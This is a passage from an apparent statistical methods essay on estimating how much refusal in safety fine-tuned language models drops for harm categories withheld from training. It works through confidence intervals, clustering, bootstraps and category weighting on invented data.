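| Rotation, tuned on unseen prompts from the trained categories | 18 | 33 | 48 |
| All pairs, settings fixed in advance | 11 | 46 | 106 |
| Nested rotation | 46 | 166 | 361 |

In nested rotation, a model trained without fraud and self-harm can serve the inner rotation of both the fraud fold and the self-harm fold. With five categories and three settings, this sharing cuts the inner runs from 60 to 30. Another 15 runs withhold one category each at every setting. They supply the five reported folds and select the comparison model's setting. Training the comparison model brings the total to 46 runs. Comparison models matched for training-set size would add to this total, and repeating every run with new seeds would multiply it.

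Nested rotation over five categories takes 46 runs, which is probably feasible for small models. Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples at a time. But 46 runs would also be enough for a plain rotation, with settings fixed in advance, over all 44 categories of SORRY-Bench. That would give a much better estimate of the spread between categories, although the individual gaps would be very noisy, with only about ten prompts per category.

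## Are the categories the whole list of harms or a sample from a longer one?

A full rotation gives the average gap for the categories on the researcher's list. How uncertain that average is depends on what the researcher wants it to describe. If the list contains every harm the developer cares about, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of prompts and the variation between training runs. If the listed categories stand in for harms that nobody has listed yet, the error bar also has to include the uncertainty from which categories were listed.

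Statisticians call the categories fixed if they are the whole list of harms and random if they are a sample from a longer one. A category's deviation is its true gap minus the average gap over the full list. Across the full list, the deviations add up to zero by definition, so they can't affect the average. In a sample they add up to zero only by chance, so the average depends on which categories were included. For example, a sample that happened to include self-harm would have a higher average than one that didn't.

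### The interval for a fixed list

In the invented data, the prompt-noise variances of the five gaps add up to 165.3. The average is the sum of the gaps divided by 5, so its variance is 165.3 divided by 5 squared, or 6.6. The square root gives a standard error of 2.57 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.0, so the 95% interval around the average of 8.0 runs from 3.0 to 13.0. The large-sample multiplier of 1.96 is reasonable because the noise estimate comes from 450 prompts, not from the spread of five gaps.

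This interval leaves out training-run noise, which matters even if the categories are the whole list. Suppose a repeated run typically shifts a model's refusal rates by 3 points. The shared comparison model then adds 9 to the variance of the average, and the other five models, which affect one gap each, together add 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. The total variance is 17.4, and the interval widens to about −0.2 to 16.2.

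Treating the five categories as a sample gives an interval of −2.2 to 18.2, based only on the spread of the gaps. Using ten times as many prompts, with the same refusal rates, would shrink the fixed-list interval to 6.4 to 9.6 (again without training-run noise) but wouldn't change the sample interval.

### The same argument about words

Psychologists have argued about this choice since the 1960s, but for words rather than harm categories. Coleman raised the problem in 1964, according to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) made it widely known. An experimenter who compares reactions to nouns and verbs usually treats the volunteers as a sample of people, but the chosen words as the whole language. If a few of the chosen nouns happen to be easy, nearly every volunteer will respond to them quickly, so recruiting more volunteers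 will make a mistaken conclusion about nouns in general look more certain.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the difference with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first. Researchers who study refusal have the same choice between "refusal fell by 8 points on average across these five categories" and "refusal carries over to unseen harms".

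Clark's remedy combines two test statistics. F1 compares the effect with its variation across people, and F2 compares it with its variation across words:

*min F′ = (F1 × F2) ÷ (F1 + F2)*

If F1 and F2 are both 6, min F′ is only 3. In an example from Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, an effect is significant by F1 and marginal by F2, but has a p-value of 0.195 by min F′.

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, checked these tests with simulations. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time with a 5% threshold. But min F′ was very conservative when the words differed little from one another, so treating words as random can also hide real effects.

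*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) applied the argument to other stimuli, such as the photographs of particular Black and White people that psychologists use to measure implicit attitudes. Westfall and colleagues then extended it to brain imaging. They reviewed 100 experiments and judged that 63 should have treated their stimuli as a sample. They knew of no original brain-imaging study that had treated both people and stimuli as samples.

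In their simulations, the choice mattered most when there were few stimuli and many participants. With moderate variation between stimuli, treating the stimuli as random reduced the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by 17% on average for 64 stimuli and 16 participants. For 16 stimuli and 64 participants, the reduction was 67%. A refusal test with thousands of prompts in five categories resembles the second case, because the claim is about categories and the test includes only a few of them.

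In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the criticism to tasks, research sites and any other factor that researchers "clearly intend to generalize over" but don't treat as random. In refusal tests, those factors would include the starting model and the judge. All five gaps come from one starting model, so even the interval of −2.2 to 18.2 is too narrow for a claim about safety fine-tuning in general.

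### Nobody drew the categories at random

One reply is that psychologists don't draw words at random either. Schuurman attributes a version of this reply to Raaijmakers and colleagues. Experimenters choose their words deliberately, and either match them across conditions or rotate them so that each word appears in every condition. If they do this carefully, differences between words largely cancel out and F1 is enough.

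This reply has some merit against raw gaps, which compare different prompts. The matched gap already follows Raaijmakers's recommendation, because it uses the same prompts in both conditions. But matching can't remove differences in how much withholding hurts each category, and those are the differences that matter for a new category.

The five categories can still be a sample from a longer list even though they weren't drawn at random. Psychologists rarely draw their volunteers at random, but they treat them as a sample because they want to draw conclusions about other people. The sample interval is less reliable without a random draw, because it accounts for chance in the choice of categories but not for a systematic difference between listed and unlisted harms. That difference could make the average too high or too low.

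### When the design settles the question

Economists face a similar choice when they study pupils in schools or workers in firms. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision to adjust for such clusters should depend on whether treatment was assigned to whole clusters and whether the population contains clusters that the study didn't sample. Economists often adjust because outcomes within a cluster are correlated, but Abadie and colleagues object that this reasoning makes it hard to explain why researchers shouldn't cluster in a randomised experiment.

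Withholding a category applies the treatment to a whole cluster, since all of its prompts leave the training data together. A researcher who withholds one randomly chosen category therefore has to allow for the spread between categories, even if the list is complete. Rotating through all the categories removes this source of uncertainty because it measures each one both with and without its prompts in the training data.

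That leaves the unsampled categories. Suppose a policy has *N* categories, and the researcher draws five at random and withholds each in turn. Using the estimate of 35 for the between-category variance, the variance of the average is:

*6.6 + (1 − 5 ÷ N) × 35 ÷ 5*

If *N* is 5, the second term disappears and the standard error is 2.6 points, as in the fixed-list calculation. It rises to 3.2 points if *N* is 10, 3.4 if *N* is 15, and 3.7 if the list is infinite. Most of the increase occurs before the list has twice as many categories as the test, so the narrow interval is defensible only when the researcher has tested nearly every category.

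### A prediction for one new category

A developer who discovers a new kind of harm may care less about the average than about that one harm. The measured gap for a new category would differ from the true average because of its own deviation and noise. The five observed gaps have a variance of 68, which serves as an estimate for the new one. The observed average is also uncertain, with a variance of 68 ÷ 5. Adding the two gives:

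*68 × (1 + 1 ÷ 5) = 68 × 1.2 = 81.6*

The standard error of the prediction is 9.03 points, which is the standard deviation of 8.25 times the square root of 1.2. With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.78, so the prediction interval is 8 plus or minus 25 points, or about −17 to 33.

This interval is for a measured gap in a category with a similar number of prompts. An interval for the true gap would be narrower. Using 35 instead of 68 for the new category's own variation gives roughly −11 to 27, but this depends on a very uncertain estimate of the spread.

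Testing more categories would narrow the prediction interval only to a limited extent. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the interval would be about −10 to 26 with 15 categories and −8 to 24 with an unlimited number. It would stay that wide because a new category would still differ from the average, even if the average were known almost exactly.

The calculation also assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with only five gaps. The lower limit is probably an artefact of that assumption. Removing related training data can help, as it did for one of Fomin's injection data sets, but a 17-point gain in refusal seems unlikely.

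A cruder prediction, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, is that the next category's gap won't exceed the largest so far, 22 points. If the new category is no different in kind from the other five, each of the six is equally likely to have the largest gap, so this prediction should be right five times in six. Reaching 95% confidence this way takes 19 categories rather than five.

### Why harm categories make a poor sample

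Both predictions assume that the new category resembles the old ones, which may not hold. Policy teams list harms because they are common, severe or illegal. A harm that isn't on the list may be missing because it is new, rare or hard to define, and a model may have seen little about it in pretraining, so its gap could be larger than the gaps for listed harms. But many additions to a policy are variations on harms already there, such as a new type of scam. The training data contains similar harms, so the gaps for these additions could be smaller.

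Harm categories also overlap, which makes them harder to count than volunteers in an experiment. Fraud and cybercrime, for example, share many requests, so it isn't obvious that they should count as two independent draws. The boundaries between categories depend on who writes the taxonomy, as with self-harm in Aegis and CatQA.

The choice of boundaries can change the result without any new evidence. Suppose the researcher divides the 50 self-harm prompts in the invented data into 25 about suicide and 25 about eating disorders, and trains no new models. The comparison model refused 45 of the 50 prompts, 23 in one half and 22 in the other. The model trained without self-harm refused 34, 17 in each half. The two gaps are then 24 and 20 points. Alternatively, the researcher could pool the cybercrime and fraud prompts, which gives one gap of 6 points. Using invented numbers throughout, the results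 are:

| Labelling | Categories | Average gap | 95% interval, categories as a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 8.0 | −2.2 to 18.2 |
| Self-harm split in two | 6 | 10.3 | 0.5 to 20.2 |
| Cybercrime and fraud merged | 4 | 9.0 | −5.1 to 23.1 |

Splitting self-harm into two categories makes the average gap statistically significant, even though the prompts, models and replies are the same. The average rises because self-harm now counts twice, and the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.57 because the extra category adds a degree of freedom. Treating the categories as a fixed list doesn't avoid the problem, because the average rises in the same way.

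The extra degree of freedom isn't real, because both halves come from the same two models and concern similar harms, so their gaps tend to be correlated. If two gaps have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2. The pair therefore counts as 2 ÷ (1 + ρ) independent categories, which is two when ρ = 0 and one when ρ = 1.

Training a separate model without each half would not fully solve this. The model trained without suicide data would still be trained on eating disorders, and vice versa, so both gaps would probably shrink. Splitting the category would then change what the test measures as well as the number of categories. Researchers can limit this problem by setting category boundaries before seeing any results, counting everything withheld in the same fold as one unit, and checking whether the conclusion still holds with broader categories.

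### Which interval fits which claim

For the invented data, a developer could make these claims:

| Claim | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Across these five categories, withholding a category lowered refusal by 8 points on average | 3.0 to 13.0, before training-run noise |
| Across harms of this general kind, the average loss is about 8 points | −2.2 to 18.2 |
| If we left out one more category like these, we would expect to measure a loss of about 8 points | −17 to 33 |

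The fixed-list interval is enough for a developer who wants to describe how one training recipe did on its own policy, or to find out whether it could collect less data for the harms already listed. But developers usually run the test to learn how a model handles harms that aren't on the list. If the list were complete and a developer had training data for every harm on it, there would be no unseen categories to worry about.

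A claim of "no memorisation" usually means that the model will refuse harms it wasn't trained on, including ones nobody has listed. The relevant interval is the sample interval if the claim is about harms on average, or the prediction interval if it is about the next harm. The interval's upper limit has to fall below whatever loss the developer considers negligible. Including zero isn't enough, because the interval from a test with very few prompts would include zero too. If the developer considers 5 points negligible, the invented data fail on all three intervals. They are consistent with an average loss of 18 points across similar harms and a measured loss of 33 points on the next one.

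## How wide should the confidence interval be with so few categories?

If a claim is about similar harms in general, the interval for the average gap has to reflect how much the gaps differ between categories. A rotation over five categories gives only five gaps to estimate this from. For the invented matched gaps, the average is 8 points, and the standard method gives an interval of −2.2 to 18.2. Depending on their assumptions, other methods give intervals that range from clearly positive to much wider than this one.

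### The t-interval

Suppose the *k* gaps are independent draws with the same mean and the same variance, σ². Because the gaps are independent, their variances add, so their sum has variance *k*σ². Dividing the sum by *k* gives the average and divides the variance by *k*², leaving σ² ÷ *k*. The standard error of the average is therefore σ ÷ √*k*.

Researchers don't know σ, so they use the standard deviation of the observed gaps, *s*. If the gaps are normally distributed, the error in the average divided by *s* ÷ √*k* follows a t-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval is:

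*average gap ± t × s ÷ √k*

For the invented matched gaps, *s* is 8.25 and *t* is 2.776, so the interval is 8.0 ± 10.2. The raw gaps have the same average but a standard deviation of 13.3, so their interval is 8.0 ± 16.6, about 60% wider. The raw gaps vary more because they also include differences in difficulty.

With the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, the interval for the matched gaps would be 0.8 to 15.2, which excludes zero. But with five normally distributed gaps, an interval calculated that way misses the true average about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

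The table shows how the multiplier and the interval change with the number of categories if *s* stays at 8.25. The last three rows use the numbers of categories in HarmBench, BeaverTails and SORRY-Bench.

| Categories | Degrees of freedom | t | Interval extends either side by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.182 | 13.1 points |
| 5 | 4 | 2.776 | 10.2 points |
| 7 | 6 | 2.447 | 7.6 points |
| 14 | 13 | 2.160 | 4.8 points |
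| 44 | 43 | 2.017 | 2.5 points |

The standard deviation of the gaps already includes between-category spread, prompt noise and each fold's training-run noise, so adding these again would count them twice.

Economists use the same calculation for clustered data. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, attribute it to Ibragimov and Müller, who estimate an effect in each cluster and then apply a t-test to the estimates. The usual justification is that an estimate from a large cluster is close to normally distributed, but MacKinnon and colleagues object that this fails if a common shift affects everything in a cluster. Harm categories have the same problem, because testing more prompts measures each category's gap more precisely but doesn't make the true gaps normally distributed.

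An interval based on only a few categories can mislead if some categories suffer much more than the rest. Suppose the true gap is 2 points in four fifths of all harm categories and 32 points in the others, for an average of 8. About a third of random samples of five categories would include none of the badly affected ones. With plenty of prompts, the interval from such a sample would be narrow, centered near 2, and would miss the true average.

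An extreme gap that does appear on the list can widen the interval while raising the average. If the self-harm gap in the invented data were 42 points instead of 22, the average would rise to 12, but the interval would widen to between −9.1 and 33.1. A researcher who checked only whether the interval included zero would find weaker evidence of a loss even though the average loss was larger. Reporting every gap alongside the interval makes this easy to spot.

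### What an interval based on prompts leaves out

MacKinnon and colleagues give a formula, known as the Moulton factor, for how far treating every prompt as independent understates the variance. If each category has *M* prompts and the effects on any two prompts in a category have a correlation of ρ, the true variance exceeds the naive one by a factor of:

*1 + (M − 1) × ρ*

In the invented data, the variance of the average is 6.6 when estimated from prompt noise alone and 13.6 when estimated from the spread of the gaps, about twice as much. The categories average 90 prompts, so a correlation of only 0.012 within categories would account for the difference. Even a correlation this small would matter more in a larger test. With 900 prompts per category, it would make the true variance almost 12 times the estimate from prompt noise alone.

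MacKinnon and colleagues also say that it never makes sense to use clusters finer than the unit that receives the treatment. In a held-out category test, that unit is the category.

Similar advice exists for language model evaluations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such evaluations, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with working out clustered standard errors for them, and reports that these can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *evalci* covers repeated answers to the same question, but prompts in the same harm category are also related.

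Another problem is the reliance on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark of only 20 questions.

Five categories are far below that threshold. The t-interval allows for the uncertainty in *s*, but it still requires the gaps to be roughly normal. The warning also applies to the refusal rate in a single category. In the invented data, the fully trained model refused 49 of 50 weapons requests, and the usual formula gives an interval of 94% to 102%. If the model had refused all 50, the interval would have zero width. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives 89.5% to 99.6% for 49 refusals and 92.9% to 100% for 50.

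### A correction for overlapping training data

The t-interval treats the gaps as independent, but the folds share most of their training categories and all use the same comparison model. Nadeau and Bengio's correction is a common way to allow for this kind of overlap.

Let ρ now be the correlation between any two gaps, which is their covariance γ divided by σ². Overlap makes *s*² too small and the variance of the average larger, as the formulas for a rotation showed. To make up for both, the researcher should multiply *s*² by:

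*1 ÷ k + ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)*

The ordinary t-interval uses only the first term. Nadeau and Bengio set ρ equal to the share of the data in the test set, which in a rotation is 1 ÷ *k*, so the second term becomes 1 ÷ (*k* − 1). For the invented data, the variance of the average is 68 × (1/5 + 1/4) = 30.6, so the standard error is 5.5 points and the interval runs from −7.4 to 23.4.

The correction is only a rule of thumb for harm categories. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for repeated random splits of one pool of observations, where the same observation can be in several test sets. A rotation tests each category only once. The value of ρ is also an assumption, which we can't check from the five gaps.

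The correction may be too large for short lists and too small for long ones. With five categories, it adds 17 to the variance, equivalent to a shared error of about 4 points. With 44 categories and the same *s*, it allows for a shared error of only 1.3 points, even though adding categories doesn't reduce the error from a shared comparison model.

Bayle and colleagues warn that the most popular tests based on cross-validation, including the cross-validated t-test and the repeated train-validation t-test, are not guaranteed to be correct. Some intervals have guarantees at any sample size, but they tend to be too wide to be useful. In one of their regression experiments, the narrowest such interval was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals.

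### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test assumes symmetry instead of normality. Its null hypothesis is that the gaps are independent and that each, whatever its size, was equally likely to be positive or negative, so a gap of 8 could just as easily have been −8.

Five gaps have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. The researcher calculates the average gap for each combination and counts how many averages are at least as far from zero as the original average. All five invented matched gaps are positive, so only the original combination and the one with every sign reversed qualify, and the p-value is 2 ÷ 32 = 0.0625. Two of the raw gaps are negative, and for those gaps 12 combinations qualify, so the p-value is 12 ÷ 32 = 0.375.

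With five categories, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 0.0625, even if every gap is 50 points. With *k* categories, the minimum is 2 ÷ 2^*k*, which is 0.031 for six. A researcher using the conventional threshold of 0.05 needs at least six categories.

The test can also produce a confidence interval. The researcher subtracts a candidate average from every gap, repeats the test, and keeps the candidate if the test doesn't reject it. With five categories, the interval runs from the smallest gap to the largest, or 2 to 22 points, at a confidence level of 93.75%. At 95%, the interval has no limits because the test can't reject any candidate.

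The test's p-value is exact only if its assumptions of symmetry and independence hold. Symmetry is doubtful when four gaps lie between 2 and 8 and the fifth is 22. Using the same comparison model for every gap also undermines independence. Suppose withholding has no effect, the prompt noise is the same as in the invented data, and each training run typically shifts a model's refusal rates by 3 points. All five gaps would then have the same sign about 16% of the time, instead of the 6.25% expected if they were independent.

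### Why resampling the categories misleads

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by creating artificial data sets from the real one. In the simplest version, the researcher draws five categories at random from the five tested, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then averages their gaps and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the averages is called the percentile interval.

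For the invented data, the percentile interval runs from 2.8 to 15.2. It has to exclude zero because the smallest observed gap is 2 points, so no resampled average can be lower than 2. The interval will exclude zero whenever all the observed gaps share a sign. If the true average were zero and the gaps were symmetric and independent, all five would share a sign one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, so these cases alone would produce more false positives than the intended 5%.

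The interval is too narrow for two other reasons. Resampling effectively divides the sum of squared differences by 5 instead of 4, which reduces the standard error from 3.7 to 3.3 points. Unlike the t multiplier, the percentile method doesn't allow for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five numbers. If the gaps are normally distributed, these two faults together make the interval miss the true average about 15% of the time.

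A more careful version, the bootstrap-t, divides the error in each resampled average by that resample's own standard error. This works better with many categories, but about 1% of resamples from the invented data contain five identical gaps, which makes their standard error zero and the division impossible.

### The wild cluster bootstrap and the cluster jackknife

The methods above are enough for a plain average of gaps. Researchers who instead fit a regression to individual replies, for example to adjust for prompt length, need a method that keeps related replies together.

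Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, studied bootstraps for this purpose. MacKinnon and colleagues credit them with the restricted wild cluster bootstrap. For a refusal test, it would work as follows:

1. Fit the regression on the assumption that withholding has no effect, and record each reply's residual, which is the difference between the actual result and the fitted one.
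2. For each category, choose +1 or −1 at random and multiply all of that category's residuals by it.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted results to create an artificial data set.
4. Fit the full regression to the artificial data and divide the estimated effect of withholding by its standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and find the share of artificial results at least as extreme as the real one.

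The residuals in a category all change sign together, so the artificial data keep the correlation between them. Every artificial data set also has the same prompts and category sizes, whereas resampling whole categories can change both.

If the data are one gap per category, the wild cluster bootstrap becomes the sign-flip test, so five categories allow only 32 combinations. The p-value also depends on how the software counts ties. One standard formula counts only bootstrap results that exceed the real one. If all five gaps are positive, none do, so the formula gives a p-value of zero, whereas counting ties would give 0.0625.

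Webb proposed getting round the limit by choosing among six multipliers instead of two, which raises the number of combinations from 32 to 7,776. This allows smaller p-values, but the evidence still comes from five categories.

The cluster jackknife estimates a standard error by leaving out one category at a time. It leaves categories out of the analysis only, so the researcher doesn't train any new models. In the invented data, the average gap is 8.0 with all five categories. It changes as follows:

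| Category left out | Average of the other four gaps | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 8.0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 9.5 | 2.25 |
| Harassment | 8.5 | 0.25 |
| Weapons | 9.5 | 2.25 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 12.25 |

The squared changes add up to 17. Multiplying by (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*, or 0.8, gives a variance of 13.6 and a standard error of 3.7 points, the same as in the t-interval. The two methods give the same standard error for any unweighted average, but they can differ for a regression or a weighted average. The table also shows how much each category affects the average.

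### How often these methods give false positives

Cameron and colleagues report that standard tests can produce too many false positives when there are 5 to 30 clusters. Their methods could reduce false-positive rates of 10% to the intended 5%.

MacKinnon and colleagues checked several methods on real American survey data about teenagers' work and schooling. They invented a policy, assigned it to random states and tested whether it appeared to have an effect. Since the policy didn't exist, a valid test should find an effect 5% of the time. They repeated this 10,000 times for each version of the experiment. One set of tests grouped the data into nine regions:

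| Method | False positives |
|---|---|
| Treating each person as independent | 42.4–62.3% |
| Usual clustered standard error, nine regions | 7.3–9.1% |
| Cluster jackknife, nine regions | 4.5–5.5% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap, nine regions | 4.9–6.8% |

The last three methods account for clustering, and all did far better than ignoring it. Intervals based on the usual clustered standard error were still somewhat too narrow, even with a t multiplier for eight degrees of freedom. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) reports a similar pattern in simulations with 24 clusters. The usual standard error gave too many false positives, especially when the clusters differed greatly in size, while the jackknife's false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

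The results support clustering in general, but they don't show that any method is reliable with five harm categories, because the survey covered nine regions and hundreds of thousands of people. MacKinnon and colleagues say that no particular number of clusters is always enough. The usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases, but it can fail with 200 in unfavourable ones. The researchers recommend comparing several methods and being especially careful with 12 or fewer clusters.

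In their analysis, a higher real minimum wage was associated with more teenagers being in school. The p-value was below one in a million when they treated people as independent. When they clustered people into nine regions, it was 0.013 using the usual clustered standard error, 0.028 using the jackknife and 0.043 using the wild cluster bootstrap. All three are below 0.05, but at a threshold of 0.02 the conclusion would depend on the method.

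### Hierarchical Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis can add outside information about how much the gaps usually vary. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. The resulting 95% credible interval contains the true average with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

In a hierarchical model, as before, each measured gap is its category's true gap plus prompt noise. The model assumes that the true gaps are normally distributed around the average gap. Both the average gap and the spread between categories need a prior. A very broad prior for the average has little effect, but the prior for the spread can change the conclusion when there are only five categories.

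To see why, suppose the researcher knew the spread in advance. The following calculations use the invented gaps and give every category the average prompt-noise variance of 33. The last column shows how well each spread fits the data, compared with the best-fitting value of 5.9 points:

| Assumed between-category spread | 95% interval for the average gap | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0 to 13.0 | 0.51 |
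| 5 points | 1.3 to 14.7 | 0.97 |
| 10 points | −2.1 to 18.1 | 0.69 |
| 20 points | −10.2 to 26.2 | 0.13 |

Assuming a spread of zero gives the same interval as for a fixed list of categories, while assuming a spread of 10 points gives almost the same interval as the t-interval. The data fit a spread of 10 points only slightly better than a spread of zero, so five gaps give little evidence about whether the categories all respond alike or differ considerably.

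In practice, the researcher doesn't know the spread, so they average over possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the data and the prior. The next table compares three priors. The first two are half-normal distributions, which are bell curves cut off at zero, so they treat small spreads as the most likely.

| Prior belief about the spread | 95% credible interval for the average gap |
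|---|---|
| Probably small (95% chance that it is below about 4 points) | 2.6 to 13.4 |
| Moderate (95% chance that it is below about 20 points) | −0.6 to 16.6 |
| Every value from 0 to 100 points equally likely | −4.2 to 20.2 |

Given the same models, prompts and replies, a researcher with the first prior would conclude that withholding a category reduces refusal on average, while one with either of the other two could not rule out an average effect of zero.

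The flat prior makes a spread between 50 and 100 points ten times as likely as one below 5, which is implausible for gaps between refusal rates. The first prior assumes much of what the experiment is meant to measure. The second seems more reasonable because the gaps in Fomin's prompt-classifier experiments had a standard deviation of about 10 points. But those classifiers were not chat models trained to refuse, so a researcher should still report results for other priors. Choosing the main prior before training starts prevents anyone from picking the one that gives the answer they prefer.

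A hierarchical model can also use the individual replies, each coded as a refusal or a non-refusal, instead of normal approximations to the gaps. It then estimates the effect of withholding in log-odds, which the researcher can convert back to percentage points. This works better for categories with refusal rates near 100%. The model still needs a prior for the spread, now in log-odds.

The prior matters less when there are more categories. With 44 categories that had the same average, variance and prompt noise as the five invented ones, the interval would extend about 2.1 points either side of the average under the first prior and about 2.5 under the flat prior.

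## How do unequal prompt counts distort the result?

Harm categories rarely contain the same number of prompts, and this can distort a held-out test in two ways. Unequal test counts make some refusal rates noisier than others, and they give the largest category the most influence on any average that counts every prompt equally. Unequal training counts mean that the models are trained on different amounts of data, because withholding a large category removes more prompts than withholding a small one.

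A category with few training prompts often has few test prompts too, because researchers tend to split one pool of prompts into training and test sets. But Kumar and colleagues tested on three benchmarks they hadn't trained on, and malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of their training prompts but 11.8% of their test prompts.

### How uneven the common data sets are

HarmBench contains 400 text prompts. Of these, 100 are copyright requests, which a separate classifier scores by checking whether the model reproduced the protected text (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, *HarmBench*, 2024). *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives the counts for the other 300. The last column below comes from *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), which randomly sampled 50 prompts for its jailbreak tests.

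| HarmBench category | Full set | Sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 13 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 7 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 8 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 8 |
| Harassment | 25 | 5 |
| General harm | 22 | 3 |

If a category has three prompts, its measured refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even if a model refuses all three, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%.

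The full set also has small categories. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, a variant of Mistral-Large labelled "helpful" complied with five of the 22 general-harm requests, while two other variants complied with none. The p-value for each comparison is 0.048, before correction for multiple comparisons. If the helpful variant had complied with one fewer request, each p-value would have been 0.11.

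BeaverTails is far more uneven. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the dataset's largest version has 79,544 training rows and 9,045 test rows labelled as violence, but only 2,024 training rows and 232 test rows labelled as self-harm, and 1,664 and 176 labelled as child abuse. Nearly half of all unsafe rows are labelled as violence, and about 1% as child abuse.

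*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 annotated question-and-answer pairs but only 16,851 prompts, so each prompt appears in about 20 rows on average. A researcher who treated the rows as independent prompts would underestimate the noise even within one category.

Some test sets are balanced across categories. Ji and colleagues compared chat models on 140 prompts, ten for each of their 14 categories. CatQA has 50 questions in each of its 11 categories, and SORRY-Bench has about ten in each of its 44. Relabelling can undo this balance, though. Kumar and colleagues combined SORRY-Bench with AdvBench and HEx-PHI and sorted the prompts into 12 new categories, each containing between 1.8% and 24.8% of the prompts.

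### Three averages of the same gaps

The invented data set has 200 cybercrime prompts, 100 fraud prompts and 50 in each of the other three categories. At least three ways of averaging its matched gaps are defensible.

The category average gives each category a fifth of the weight. The prompt-weighted average gives each category its share of the 450 prompts. The third average uses random-effects weights, a standard method for combining results that differ in precision. It weights each category by:

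*1 ÷ (between-category variance + prompt-noise variance of its gap)*

The earlier estimate of the between-category variance was 35. Cybercrime's prompt-noise variance is 10.4, so its weight is 1 ÷ (35 + 10.4), or 0.0220. The five weights add up to 0.0849, so cybercrime's share is 25.9%.

| Category (invented data) | Matched gap | Equal weight | Prompt weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
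| Cybercrime | 8 | 20% | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| Fraud | 2 | 20% | 22.2% | 25.4% |
| Harassment | 6 | 20% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| Weapons | 2 | 20% | 11.1% | 25.3% |
| Self-harm | 22 | 20% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| **Average gap** | | **8.0** | **7.3** | **6.4** |

The prompt-weighted average is the right one if each category's share of the test prompts matches its share of users' requests. It usually doesn't, because the counts depend on which prompts were easy to collect. Here the first two averages are close only because the largest category happens to have a gap of 8. If self-harm had 200 prompts and cybercrime had 50, with the same gaps, the prompt-weighted average would be 12.0.

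Random-effects weights can distort the result even when prompt counts are equal. Weapons and self-harm have 50 prompts each, but weapons gets twice the weight because its gap has less prompt noise. The variance of a refusal rate *p* depends on *p*(100 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* approaches 100%. The weapons rates are 98% and 96%, so the prompt-noise variance of the gap is 11.6, compared with 61.5 for self-harm.

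A category near 100% refusal also has little room for a large gap in percentage points. The method therefore tends to give the most weight to small gaps, which lowers the average. This effect grows as the estimated between-category variance falls. With another common estimator, that variance is about 14 instead of 35, and the average drops to 5.9. Assuming no variation between categories would give 5.2.

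Measuring the gaps in log-odds reverses which category gets more weight. On this scale, the prompt-noise variance of the weapons gap is about five times that of the self-harm gap, because there are so few failures to refuse weapons prompts that the odds are hard to estimate. The weights therefore depend on the researcher's choice of scale as well as on the data.

A researcher can remove most of this effect by calculating every category's noise from the same average variance per prompt, so that categories with equal prompt counts get equal weights. For the invented data, this raises the random-effects average from 6.4 to 7.6.

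### Pooling the prompts

A common mistake is to ignore the categories and treat the test as one large sample. In the invented data, the fully trained model refused 413 of the 450 prompts, or 91.8%. The models trained without each prompt's category refused 380, or 84.4%. The difference is 7.3 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval of 3.1 to 11.5 points under the usual formula for two proportions.

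The pooled interval excludes zero, while the category-level interval of −2.2 to 18.2 includes it. The pooled calculation is roughly right for these five categories in these proportions, apart from training-run noise. It is wrong for harms in general because it assumes that another cybercrime prompt is as informative as a prompt from an untested category.

If the researcher added 1,800 cybercrime prompts and the refusal rates stayed the same, the pooled interval would shrink to about 6 to 10 points, but the researcher would learn nothing more about the other four categories or any new one.

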